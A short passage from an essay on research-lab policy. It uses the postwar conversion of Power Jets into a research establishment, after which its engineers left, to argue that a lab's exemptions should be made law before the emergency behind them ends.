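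Exemptions let a lab buy and hire faster, but they can't make researchers stay, and they may not last. The minister responsible for Power Jets, defending the decision to turn it into a research establishment, said the government couldn't have done this during the war because it couldn't risk disrupting the work. The government made the change within a year of the war's end, and the engineers left. A lab whose freedom depends on an emergency could lose its staff in the same way when the emergency ends, so any exemptions it needs should be written into law before then.
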